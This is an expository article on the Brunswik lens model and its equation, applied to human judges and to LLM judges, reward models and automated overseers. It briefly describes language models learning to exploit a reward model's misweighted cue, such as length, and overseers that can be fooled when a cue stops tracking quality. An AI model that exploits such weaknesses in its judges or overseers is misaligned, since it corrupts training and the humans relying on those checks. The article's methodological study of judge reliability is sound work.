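# Knowledge and consistency in the accuracy of AI judges and overseers

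## What it means to split a judge's accuracy into parts

Judgment research is a branch of psychology that studies how well people estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as a patient's intelligence or tomorrow's weather. A judge is any person or system that scores, ranks or approves cases, and its verdict is the score, rank or decision it gives. Since the 1960s, researchers have broken a judge's accuracy into parts, two of which depend on the judge. Knowledge is how well the judge weighs the evidence, and consistency is how reliably it applies that weighting from case to case. The same distinction applies to the AI systems that now grade the output of other AI systems and sometimes decide whether to approve it.

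Suppose Ruth and Tom each mark the same 100 student proofs as valid or invalid, and each is correct on 70 of them. Ruth judges every proof by its length and confident wording, and if she marks them all again, she makes the same 30 errors. Tom checks whether each step follows from the one before, as a marker should, but he reads some proofs closely and skims others. When he marks them all again, he also makes about 30 errors, many of them on different proofs than the first time.

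A head of department who sees only two scores of 70 cannot tell what help to offer. Ruth needs to learn what makes a proof right, and having her mark everything three times and taking the majority verdict would leave her score at 70. Tom already looks for the right thing, so a lesson in logic would do little for him, but taking the majority would help. If he has a 30 per cent chance of error on every script, and his errors on separate readings are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 78 times in 100 and the majority of five about 84. In practice, some scripts are hard on every reading, so the gain is usually smaller.

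### Brunswik's lens

This split is based on the lens model of Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist who studied perception, first in Vienna and later at Berkeley. Someone looking at a distant house can't see its size directly and must infer it from cues such as the image on the retina and the sharpness of the outline. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues credit the original idea of a lens to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik contributed the experiments and the measurement.

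The criterion is the true state or outcome that the judge is trying to get right. Cues are observable features of a case that may bear on the criterion. *Flesh on the bones* (Kaufmann, 2009) gives the example of a teacher who estimates how well each pupil will read at the end of the year. The criterion is the pupil's score on a standardised test, the cues include present reading ability and the family's socio-economic status, and the judgment is the teacher's estimate. In the diagram, lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge again on the judgment, like rays of light passing through a lens. Even the best teacher will misjudge some pupils, because the cues leave out much of what determines how well a pupil reads by the end of the year.

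Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it correlates with the criterion, and a use, which is how strongly it correlates with the judge's verdicts. A judge's use of a cue may not match its validity. For example, colour is a valid cue to the ripeness of a banana, but a sticker on the skin is not. A shopper can go wrong by choosing by sticker, by ignoring colour, or by using colour backwards and taking brown bananas for unripe ones. Ruth's trouble with the proofs is that she makes heavy use of length, a cue with little validity. Brunswik called validity "ecological validity", a phrase that many psychologists now use for the realism of an experiment.

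Validity depends on which cases the judge sees. An admissions officer at a selective university learns how school grades, test scores and essays predict first-year marks among applicants whose grades are nearly all good. The weights that work there may predict poorly at a college that admits almost everyone. Brunswik concluded that researchers should sample cases as carefully as they sample people, which he called representative design. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) note in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that few later studies of judgment did so.

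### Hammond's clinicians

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the lens model from perception to clinical judgment in 1955. In the study he used as his illustration, 10 clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was each patient's score on an IQ test.

Hammond measured accuracy with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two lists of figures rise and fall together along a straight line. If every extra point of true IQ went with the same extra amount in a clinician's estimate, the correlation would be 1. It would be 0 if the estimates had no straight-line relation to the scores, and negative if the estimates tended to fall as the scores rose. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the correlation, so a clinician who placed every patient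 exactly 20 points too high could still score 1. Researchers call the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the criterion the judge's achievement.

The median achievement of the 10 clinicians was 0.47. To explain that figure, Hammond used the four most valid Rorschach factors as cues and fitted a linear model that predicted the patients' IQ scores from a weighted sum of the four. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.479 with the scores, so the typical clinician was about as accurate as the model. When the clinicians also had the verbal record of the patients' responses, their median rose to 0.64, which shows that the full test allowed more accurate judgments than the model made from the four cues.

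The clinicians reasoned differently from one another, even though their median was near the model's figure. Hammond fitted a separate linear model to each clinician's estimates and compared its weights with those in the model of IQ. He found that some clinicians were using invalid cues and others were neglecting valid ones. The models also predicted the clinicians' estimates well, with a median correlation of 0.85 between prediction and estimate when Hammond fitted each model on 39 patients and tested it on the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The clinicians could not accurately state the weights they attached to the cues. These findings supported Hammond's proposal that psychologists should study the clinician as an instrument rather than as someone who reads instruments.

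Hammond's 1955 paper also covered a case with no criterion. Clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, but no objective measure of the response existed. Hammond could still compare the weights that two clinicians, a medic and a psychologist, gave to the cues and see how far they agreed, but he could not find out which of them was right. Regressing a judge's verdicts on the cues in this way is called policy capturing, and Dhami and Mumpower report that the version without a criterion became the most common use of the lens model.

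In 1964, Hammond, his colleagues and the statistician Ledyard Tucker expressed the lens model as an equation. It describes a judge's achievement in terms of knowledge, consistency, the predictability of the criterion and a remainder that the linear models do not capture.

### Three kinds of AI judge

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, usually those of another language model. It typically receives a question, an answer and a list of grading rules, and returns a score. Developers use the scores to compare models, because human graders are slow and expensive. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what language models know about the foundations of early reading, uses three LLM judges to mark short answers in English and Kiswahili. Pairs of judges agreed on 92.8 to 96.4 per cent of the English answers and on slightly more of the Kiswahili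 ones. High agreement makes careless marking less likely, but it is weaker evidence of knowledge, because three markers who all favoured long answers, as Ruth does, would also agree with one another.

A reward model is a model trained on preference verdicts. People, or sometimes another AI system, choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, or generate several answers and keep the top one, without anyone having to read individual scores. A wrong weight in a reward model can do more damage than the same wrong weight in a benchmark, because the language model learns to exploit it. For example, if scores rise with length regardless of quality, training will tend to produce longer answers. Weller and Barkett (2026) add in *Whose Alignment?*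 that such training often pools many people's preferences, and so may build in consensus values where an organisation wanted its own.

An automated overseer is a judge whose verdict decides whether an AI system's output or action is accepted, corrected or stopped. The same language model could grade a benchmark or act as an overseer, depending on what follows from its verdict. The nearest published example is *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), which tests models as automated decision gates. It reports each model's accuracy as AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and separately reports how often the model's decisions flip under certain alterations. Nimble-9B had an AUC of 0.91 and Qwen3.6-27B, in its "verbal" setting, 0.90. Under the alteration labelled "swapped", Nimble-9B flipped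 4.2% of its decisions and Qwen3.6-27B flipped 47.8%. Someone choosing a gate by AUC alone would see almost no difference between the two. The flip rates show a fault that AUC does not, although they do not measure consistency in the lens model's sense.

What counts as accuracy for these systems depends on the criterion, which for LLM judges and reward models is usually human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a small language model and used their average as the standard for two LLM judges. The standard was steady, since the average correlation between pairs of people was 0.967. But a judge's achievement against it still means agreement with those nine people, who could share a mistake. One of the judges, LLaMA-3-8B, scored answers 23 points higher than the people did on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. A difference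 of that size would not lower the judge's correlation with the people if it were the same for every answer.

Questions with checkable answers make it possible to measure accuracy without relying on opinion. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and most of the texts have a record of how they were produced that shows the correct answer. He also used statements that are plainly true or false. But many of the qualities people want an AI judge to assess, such as helpfulness or tact, have no answer key.

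A judge can be checked against later outcomes, such as the pupil's reading score at the end of the year. For an overseer, the natural criterion is whether an action it approved caused harm. These outcomes arrive late and only for some cases. When an overseer stops an action, nobody learns what the action would have done, so wrongful refusals are much harder to count than wrongful approvals. Weller and Barkett used past institutional decisions as a substitute, comparing language models with the European Court of Human Rights on 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial, and with historical credit decisions from Germany. A model that matched the credit decisions perfectly might be copying discrimination against women or foreign workers, so Weller and Barkett do not treat a closer match as always better.

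### Bootstrapping as a model of the judge

Hammond's linear models of his clinicians suggest that if a weighted sum can predict a judge's verdicts on new cases, it could replace the judge. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. The model is fitted to the judge's own verdicts, without using the criterion. A model fitted to the criterion is called an outcome model, and building one requires the true answers for a good number of cases.

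Bootstrapping also has an unrelated meaning in statistics, where it is a way of measuring uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the same data. Both meanings occur in research on AI judges. Tiwari, for example, reports bootstrap confidence intervals from 5,000 resamples, which is the statistical meaning and doesn't involve a model of the judge.

Bootstrapping, which replaces a judge with a formula fitted to the judge's own decisions, can correct weights that are applied unevenly but not weights that are wrong. A formula fitted to Tom's marking would include the weight he gives to whether the steps follow and apply it to every script alike, without his skimming. A formula fitted to Ruth's marking would still reward length as much as she does. Bootstrapping often improves on the accuracy of human judges. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results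 from 259 judgment tasks and found an average achievement of 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models.

### How much of the AI evidence is direct

Very little of the evidence on AI judges uses the lens model equation, but Laubrock computed its knowledge component, the correlation between the linear prediction of the criterion and the linear prediction of the judge's verdicts. When one model family, Qwen3, judged chat messages, this correlation was −0.53 before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant and −0.61 after it. The negative values mean that the models used the measured cues largely in the wrong direction.

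Weller and Barkett measure a similar quantity. They fit one set of cue weights to an institution's decisions and another to a language model's, then measure how closely the two sets align in direction. The result can differ from the knowledge component when cues overlap, because two judges can then rely on different cues and still reach nearly the same verdicts.

Most other studies address the question indirectly, often by showing a judge the same case more than once. Tiwari found that LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3 per cent of answers the same score on all three readings, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for an LLM judge that marked passages in AI-generated stories. On the Hausa stories, the overlap between the judge's own runs was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its overlap with the human annotations,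 counting only exact matches, was 0.08. The human annotators agreed with one another much less than the judge agreed with itself, so part of that gap may come from inconsistency in the human annotations.

The consistency in the equation is how well a linear model of the cues reproduces the judge's verdicts, so a judge can be repeatable in this way without being fully consistent. For example, a judge that always took ten points off any answer containing a semicolon would give the same scores every time, but a model built on cues such as correctness and clarity would fail to predict some of them. Changing the wording of the instructions tests a third property, the judge's sensitivity to wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds LLM judges much more sensitive to wording when they assess images than when they assess text.

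*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) provides indirect evidence about knowledge. It tested 13 language models on 500 invented scenarios and measured separately whether a model could identify a cue when asked about it and whether the cue affected the model's decision. Models that recognised the same evidence relied on it to very different degrees. These results describe cue use and do not include estimates of achievement or any of the equation's components. Even indirect measurements are scarce for reward models and automated overseers, and much of what can be said about their knowledge and consistency is inferred from the equation.

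## The lens model equation

The lens model equation expresses a judge's achievement in terms of four other correlations:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

| Symbol | Name | The two things it correlates |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | The judge's verdicts and the criterion |
| R_e | Predictability | The criterion and a linear prediction of it from the cues |
| R_s | Consistency | The judge's verdicts and a linear prediction of them from the same cues |
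| G | Matching, the knowledge component | The two linear predictions |
| C | Unmodelled agreement | What the two linear predictions leave unexplained |

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published an early version of the equation in *Psychological Review* in 1964. It added up the differences between the judge's use of each cue and that cue's validity. Later that year Tucker replaced the sum with a single correlation, G, and Kaufmann notes that Tucker's version became the standard one.

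### Two regressions on the same cues

For every case, an analyst needs the values of the cues, the judge's verdict and the criterion. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* uses the example of a study by Einhorn, in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. The criterion was how many months each patient survived. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list three pathologists, 193 judgments and nine cues for this study.

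The analyst first finds the weighted sum of the nine cues that best predicts survival, where "best" means the smallest total of squared errors. A second regression finds the weighted sum of the same nine cues that best predicts one pathologist's verdicts. Each regression divides the figure it predicts into two parts:

Y_e = P_e + U_e

Y_s = P_s + U_s

Y_e is the criterion and Y_s is the verdict. The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, the psychologists' word for the person under study. P is the linear prediction and U is what the prediction leaves unexplained.

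To get from here to the equation, rescale Y_e and Y_s so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rescaling leaves every correlation as it was, and it makes r_a equal to the covariance of Y_e and Y_s, which is the average of their products. Multiplying out the two sums gives four covariances:

r_a = cov(P_e, P_s) + cov(P_e, U_s) + cov(U_e, P_s) + cov(U_e, U_s)

The middle two are zero. If U_s were correlated with one of the cues, the analyst could reduce the squared error by changing that cue's weight, so the best weights leave U_s uncorrelated with every cue. P_e is a weighted sum of the cues, so U_s is uncorrelated with P_e too. The covariance of U_e and P_s is zero for the same reason.

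A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. P_e and U_e don't correlate, so their variances add up to the variance of Y_e, which is 1. The share that belongs to P_e is R_e², which gives P_e a standard deviation of R_e and U_e a standard deviation of √(1 − R_e²). On the judge's side the standard deviations are R_s and √(1 − R_s²). The two remaining covariances are therefore:

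cov(P_e, P_s) = G R_e R_s

cov(U_e, U_s) = C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Their sum is the lens model equation. Kaufmann and Wittmann describe it as a precise mathematical identity. It therefore holds for any judge, even one that flips a coin, provided the analyst uses the same cues and cases in both regressions. The judge doesn't have to combine the cues as a weighted sum. Most of the method's difficulties arise in deciding what the analyst may conclude from the size of each term.

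### What the terms measure

Predictability, R_e, depends on the task and the chosen cues. If nine features of a biopsy slide have little to do with how long patients live, R_e will be low for every pathologist who uses them. When C is 0, no judge's accuracy can exceed R_e, and a judge reaches that limit only with perfect matching and perfect consistency.

Matching (G) and consistency (R_s) are properties of the judge. G is the achievement the judge would have if the cues predicted the criterion perfectly and the judge followed its own weights perfectly. Karelaia and Hogarth also report the product G R_s, which describes the judge's contribution separately from the difficulty of the task. Earlier writers called this product "performance" or "linear cognitive ability". It allows a rough comparison between judges whose tasks differ greatly in predictability, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature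 and forecasting next year's share prices.

C is positive when the judge and the criterion depart from their linear predictions in the same direction on the same cases. Karelaia and Hogarth say this can happen because the analyst has left out a cue or because the judge uses the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't reproduce. A pathologist who correctly takes into account something on the slide that is not among the nine cues will have a positive C. Some writers therefore call C unmodelled knowledge. C can be negative if what the judge adds to the measured cues is misleading.

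Average values from studies of human judges, which the next section describes, are 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. The first term of the equation is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or 0.51. The second is 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.02. The second term is small both because C is small and because the two square roots shrink it. With these values of R_e and R_s, even a C of 1 would make the second term only 0.37.

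### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Judgmental bootstrapping replaces Y_s with P_s. The accuracy of P_s is its covariance with the criterion, G R_e R_s, divided by the standard deviation of P_s, which is R_s. This gives G R_e, which does not depend on the judge's inconsistency or on C.

Kaufmann and Wittmann measure the success of bootstrapping as the model's accuracy minus the judge's:

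G R_e − r_a = G R_e (1 − R_s) − C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The model is more accurate than the judge when G R_e (1 − R_s), the accuracy the judge loses by departing from its own weights, is greater than the C term, the accuracy it gains from whatever the weights leave out. With the average human values, the loss from inconsistency is 0.64 × 0.20, or 0.128. The two square roots multiply to 0.368, so C would have to exceed 0.128 ÷ 0.368, or about 0.35, for the judge to do better than the model, and the average C is a seventh of that.

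In the following table, G stays at 0.81 and R_e at 0.79 while the judge's consistency varies. The first three columns of results use C = 0, and the last gives the value of C at which the judge would be as accurate as the model.

| R_s | Judge's achievement | Model's achievement | Gain | C needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
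| 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

As R_s approaches 1, the model and the judge give almost the same verdicts, so the possible gain shrinks towards zero. The amount of unmodelled agreement needed to cancel the gain shrinks too. A linear model of a very consistent judge can therefore improve on the judge only slightly, and it can easily do slightly worse.

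In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic task conditions. He argued that people could therefore use it even without a criterion to check it against. That advice depends on conditions that are realistic for human judges, whose G is usually well above zero. If G is negative, G R_e (1 − R_s) is also negative, and applying the judge's weights more consistently makes the verdicts worse unless C is negative enough to compensate. The Qwen3 models in Laubrock's study had a negative G, which nobody could have known without a criterion.

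### Two hypothetical judges

Suppose a person and an AI system judge the same cases, with R_e at 0.79 and C at 0 for both. The person has the average human values, 0.81 for G and 0.80 for R_s. The AI judge weighs the cues less well but applies its weights more consistently, with a G of 0.60 and an R_s of 0.97. The AI judge's figures are invented for this example.

| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
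| Achievement now | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| With perfect consistency (R_s = 1) | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| With perfect matching (G = 1) | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The two remedies would increase the human judge's achievement by almost the same amount. For the AI judge, perfect consistency would add only 0.014 to achievement. Raising its G from 0.60 to the human judge's 0.81 would increase its achievement from 0.46 to 0.62, well above the human's 0.51.

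Like Ruth with her 100 proofs, the AI judge would gain little from methods that make judges steadier, such as keeping the wording of the instructions constant or averaging several runs. To raise G, a developer would have to change which features of a case affect the verdict, by using different instructions, better training labels or a different model.

### Consistency and repeatability

At one point, Kaufmann's dissertation explains R_s as the similarity of a teacher's repeated estimates. That describes repeatability, but a perfectly repeatable judge can have an R_s as low as 0.

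Suppose an automated overseer approves large payments from companies and small payments from individuals, and stops all others. It follows this rule every time, so its repeatability is perfect. If the four kinds of payment are equally common, it approves half of the large payments, half of the small ones, and half of those from each type of customer. Neither payment size nor customer type then correlates with the verdict, so the best linear prediction is the same for every payment and R_s is 0.

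If the rule is also correct, the overseer's achievement is 1. R_e is also 0, G is undefined because neither model's predictions vary, and C is 1, so all of the overseer's accuracy comes from the second term of the equation. A linear model fitted to the overseer's verdicts would fail to predict them, but the analyst could fix this by adding a third cue for whether the size of the payment suits the kind of customer. R_s would then be 1, without any change in the overseer.

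Omitting a cue that the judge uses can also lower R_s. Suppose an LLM judge gives equal weight to the correctness and the politeness of an answer, and the two vary independently. If the analyst records only correctness, R_s can't exceed 0.71 (the square root of one half), however consistent the judge is. A low R_s may therefore mean that the judge is erratic, that it uses cues in combination, or that it uses something the analyst didn't measure. Having the judge repeat some of the cases distinguishes the first possibility from the other two.

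Repeatability does set an upper limit on R_s. Each verdict can be treated as the judge's long-run average for that case plus a random departure from it. The reliability of the verdicts, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from the long-run averages. It's also the expected correlation between two separate readings of the same cases. No cue can predict a random departure, so apart from overfitting, R_s² can't be greater than ρ. For example, a judge with a reliability of 0.64 can't have an R_s above 0.80.

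### Averaging repeats and fitting a model

Averaging several readings of the same case cancels some of the random departures. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average of k readings:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single reading has a reliability of 0.80, the average of three readings has a reliability of 0.92, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.95. Each additional reading adds less than the one before.

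Suppose the human judge in the example above has a reliability of 0.80. Its R_s is also 0.80, below the limit of 0.89, so some of its inconsistency is random and the rest is a steady departure from the linear model. It might, for instance, always react strongly to one unusual combination of cues. Averaging three readings raises its achievement from 0.51 to 0.55, five readings raise it to 0.56, and unlimited readings would raise it only to 0.57. The linear model reaches 0.64 because it leaves out the steady departures as well as the random ones.

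Removing the steady departures is an advantage here only because C is 0, so they contain no information about the criterion. If C were 0.40, a single reading would achieve 0.66 and the model would still achieve 0.64, while the average of five readings would achieve 0.72. Averaging keeps whatever the judge reliably knows beyond the measured cues. An analyst who has a criterion can compare the two methods directly, but one who doesn't has to guess C to choose between them.

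The formula also assumes that the departures are independent from one reading to the next. If an LLM judge returns the same score every time, as some of the judges in the previous section nearly did, averaging its scores doesn't improve accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that repeated samples from a single prompt measure only the randomness of the model's text generation. Measuring a judge's sensitivity to wording requires several versions of the instructions.

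Reliability depends on the cases as well as on the judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten elements, and computed KR-20, which reflects how closely the marks for different elements correlate. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for a set of marks with no errors. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 per cent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 does not measure repeatability, but differences in answer quality also affect repeatability and every correlation in the lens model equation. A judge tested on answers of nearly equal quality tends to have a lower r_a than the same judge tested on a mixture of excellent and terrible ones.

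### Which cues, and how they overlap

Achievement is the only term that stays the same when the analyst changes the list of cues. Adding a cue that the judge uses well moves some of the judge's accuracy out of the C term and into G R_e R_s. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, the average C was 0.03 when researchers supplied the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out themselves. They infer that the second group of judges was using information the researchers hadn't included. The same problem is likely to arise with an LLM judge, which reads the whole answer, while the analyst may have measured only its length, vocabulary and a few ratings. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends the method to compare judgment systems that rely on different sets of cues.

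*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* notes that the equation doesn't contain the weights of individual cues. A high G therefore doesn't show that the judge relies on the right cues. Suppose correctness alone predicts the criterion, and an AI judge relies only on length. If length and correctness correlate at 0.90 in the test cases, the judge's G is 0.90. Once the systems under review learn to write long wrong answers, the correlation might fall to 0.20, and G would fall to 0.20 too, although the judge hadn't changed.

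Overlapping cues also make the weights hard to estimate, since many sets of weights give nearly the same predictions. Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, examined how matching behaves mathematically, and Karelaia and Hogarth credit his work with showing limits on how far researchers can interpret G. Karelaia and Hogarth saw little sign of the problem in their data, but most of their studies had only two or three cues, and many used cues that didn't overlap. Features measured from written text probably do overlap.

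Some psychologists object that the regressions don't describe judgment at all. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* argues that researchers who used them came to study achievement, an outcome, instead of the process Brunswik cared about. Part of that process is substitution, in which a judge who can't see one cue uses another that usually goes with it. Karelaia and Hogarth accept that a single set of weights for all cases misses this. A judge who substitutes cues sensibly may therefore have a lower R_s than one who applies the same formula every time. The objection matters less if the purpose is to predict how accurate a replacement for the judge would be, because G R_e is the accuracy of the linear model however the judge decides.

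### Overfitting

A regression with many cues and few cases will fit some of the random variation in the verdicts. If the verdicts are pure noise, the expected R_s² is the number of cues divided by one less than the number of cases. In one study on Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, students assessed the risk of violence for 40 patients from 19 cues. Fitting all 19 cues to 40 random verdicts would give an expected R_s² of 0.49, so a judge with no policy would appear to have a consistency of about 0.7.

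The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which the analyst fits the weights on some of the cases and tests them on the rest. In Laubrock's lens model analysis, R_e was 0.56 on the cases used to fit the weights and 0.40 under ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a tenth of the data at a time. He kept each human text together with all the AI texts derived from it, so that the model couldn't do well just because the same topic appeared in both the fitting and test data.

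Karelaia and Hogarth say that only new cases can really test a bootstrapping model. But with cross-validation, the equation no longer holds exactly. The best weights for one set of cases can leave unexplained parts that are correlated with the cues in another set, so the two covariances that were zero in the derivation may not be zero here. An analyst who reports cross-validated values should expect r_a to differ slightly from the sum of the two terms.

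### Yes/no and pairwise verdicts

Many overseers either approve an action or stop it. An analyst can code the verdict as 1 or 0 and run the same regressions, but a weighted sum can then predict values below 0 or above 1. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a 1. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* used this approach for nurses' judgements of whether patients were at risk. Its version of the equation has four terms, because the two covariances that are zero in the linear version can be nonzero here. The study therefore adds one correlation between the predicted criterion and the unexplained part of the verdict, and another between the predicted verdict and the unexplained part of the criterion.

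*Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (2016) compared four methods on the same data. Logistic regression accounted for the highest proportion of achievement, but it was more vulnerable to overlapping cues than the linear methods when there were few cases. For up to a quarter of the participants, the cue identified as most important depended on the method. Using judges' confidence ratings to turn their yes-or-no judgments into graded scores raised achievement slightly. An LLM judge's verdicts could be turned into graded scores in a similar way if the analyst can see the probability it gives to each verdict.

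With two yes/no variables, the correlation also has a ceiling that depends on how often each is a yes. If half of all proposed actions are safe and an overseer approves 90 per cent of them, its achievement can't be above about 0.33, even if it approves every safe action. The percentage of correct verdicts can also mislead, because it includes agreement that would occur by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and compared their raw agreement with the reference verdicts to kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 69 per cent of the cases.

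When a judge chooses the better of two answers, the natural cues are differences between them, such as the length of the first answer minus the length of the second. A logistic regression on these differences estimates how much each one affects the choice. The constant term shows whether the judge favours the first answer when the two are equal on every measured cue. This position preference is a fault in the judge, so the analyst shouldn't build it into a model that replaces the judge.

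### Errors that a correlation misses

Legates and McCabe (1999), in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, warned that correlations are insensitive to additive and proportional differences between predictions and observations, and too sensitive to extreme values. The warning also applies to judges. Every term in the lens model equation stays the same if a judge's scores are all too high by the same amount or spread out twice as widely.

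LLM judges differ in leniency. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, had five LLM judges score the same responses and used a statistical model to estimate each judge's leniency. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient and Claude 4.5 Haiku the strictest, with a gap of 1.10 logits. On a scale from 0 to 1, a response that an average judge would score at 0.50 would get about 0.64 from Gemini and 0.37 from Claude. The two judges could still rank all the responses in the same order.

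Zhu's judge had an r_a of 0.921 against the correct totals, but its scores out of ten were on average 0.46 marks too high. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the checklist elements that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. If a developer used its scores to decide which answers passed, too many would pass, and the developer could not tell this from the high correlation.

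Forecasting researchers have a measure that includes these errors. A skill score compares the judge's average squared error with the error of always guessing the mean of the criterion. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge no better than the constant guess scores 0. It has three parts:

skill = r_a² − (r_a − s_s / s_e)² − ((m_s − m_e) / s_e)²

Here m_s and s_s are the mean and standard deviation of the verdicts, and m_e and s_e are those of the criterion. The second part penalizes verdicts that are spread too widely or too narrowly, and the third penalizes a constant offset. For Zhu's judge, the offset penalty is about 0.04. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) combines a score of this kind with the lens model. It also separates how reliably a forecaster takes in information from how reliably the forecaster processes it, two sources of error that R_s combines.

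Squared error still penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Karelaia and Hogarth note that this assumption is built into the lens model equation and may not suit judgments outside the laboratory. It rarely suits an overseer, since approving a harmful action may be far worse than stopping a harmless one. Two overseers with the same achievement can make these errors in very different proportions, so anyone choosing between them also needs to know how often each one wrongly approves and wrongly refuses.

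## Human judges and the models that outperformed them

The average values for human judges come from a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, which pooled the results of earlier studies. They reviewed about 200 works and found 78, written between 1954 and 2006, that gave full or nearly full figures for the lens model equation. These works cover 259 task environments, each a set of cases that people judged under one set of conditions. An average of 19 people took part in each environment, and in total the participants made almost 320,000 judgments.

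| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.91 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unmodelled agreement (C) | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of a model of the judge (G R_e) | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

In a typical environment people weighed the cues well. The mean of G is lower than its median because a minority of environments with poor matching pull it down. The small C is partly an assumption, since Karelaia and Hogarth entered 0 for the many experimental papers that gave no value. Each figure averages the people in an environment, so the table doesn't show how much individual judges differ.

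Knowledge accounted for more of the difference between environments than consistency did. Achievement had a correlation of 0.77 with G, 0.52 with R_s and 0.40 with R_e. G and R_s also correlated with each other, at 0.42, so groups that weighed the cues well also tended to apply their weights consistently. Most real judges are less clear-cut than Ruth and Tom, who have one fault each.

An achievement of 0.55 probably overstates how well people judge in their ordinary work. *A meta-analysis of judgment achievement as defined by the lens model equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) found an average of 0.42 across 43 tasks, with a low of 0.22 in psychology. Most of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments let people practise over many trials. In the 67 that gave people no chance to learn, average achievement was 0.44.

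### What makes human judges better or worse

People weigh cues less well when there are more of them. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average G of 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. R_s hardly changed, so judges with more cues seem to follow a worse policy about as consistently.

Achievement also varied with how people got the information. In environments with more than three cues, it was 0.62 for people who had to work out the cue values themselves and 0.46 for people who were given them. Working out the values went with better matching (0.80 against 0.67) but lower consistency (0.75 against 0.83). The two groups come from different studies, whose tasks also differed in other ways.

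People did best when all the cues were equally important, with a G of 0.91. When each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined, G was 0.80 and R_s was 0.74, compared with an R_s of 0.82 in the other environments. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start a task with a simplified idea of it and use a strategy that fits that idea.

Before adjustment, experts matched the environment less well than novices, with a G of 0.68 against 0.83. But the experts' tasks were less predictable, and their C was higher, at 0.17 against 0.03. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for predictability and C, experts and novices no longer differed in matching, and experts were more consistent, though not by enough to produce a difference in achievement. The experts' C is the highest of any group in the meta-analysis, which suggests that a weighted sum of the measured cues doesn't capture everything experts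 know.

Researchers have also tried to teach judges with several kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, judges learn the right answer after each case. With cognitive feedback, they see the weights they have been using, and with task information, they see the weights that predict the criterion. Over an average of 103 practice trials, achievement rose by 0.18, and G R_s, the judges' own contribution to it, rose by 0.20.

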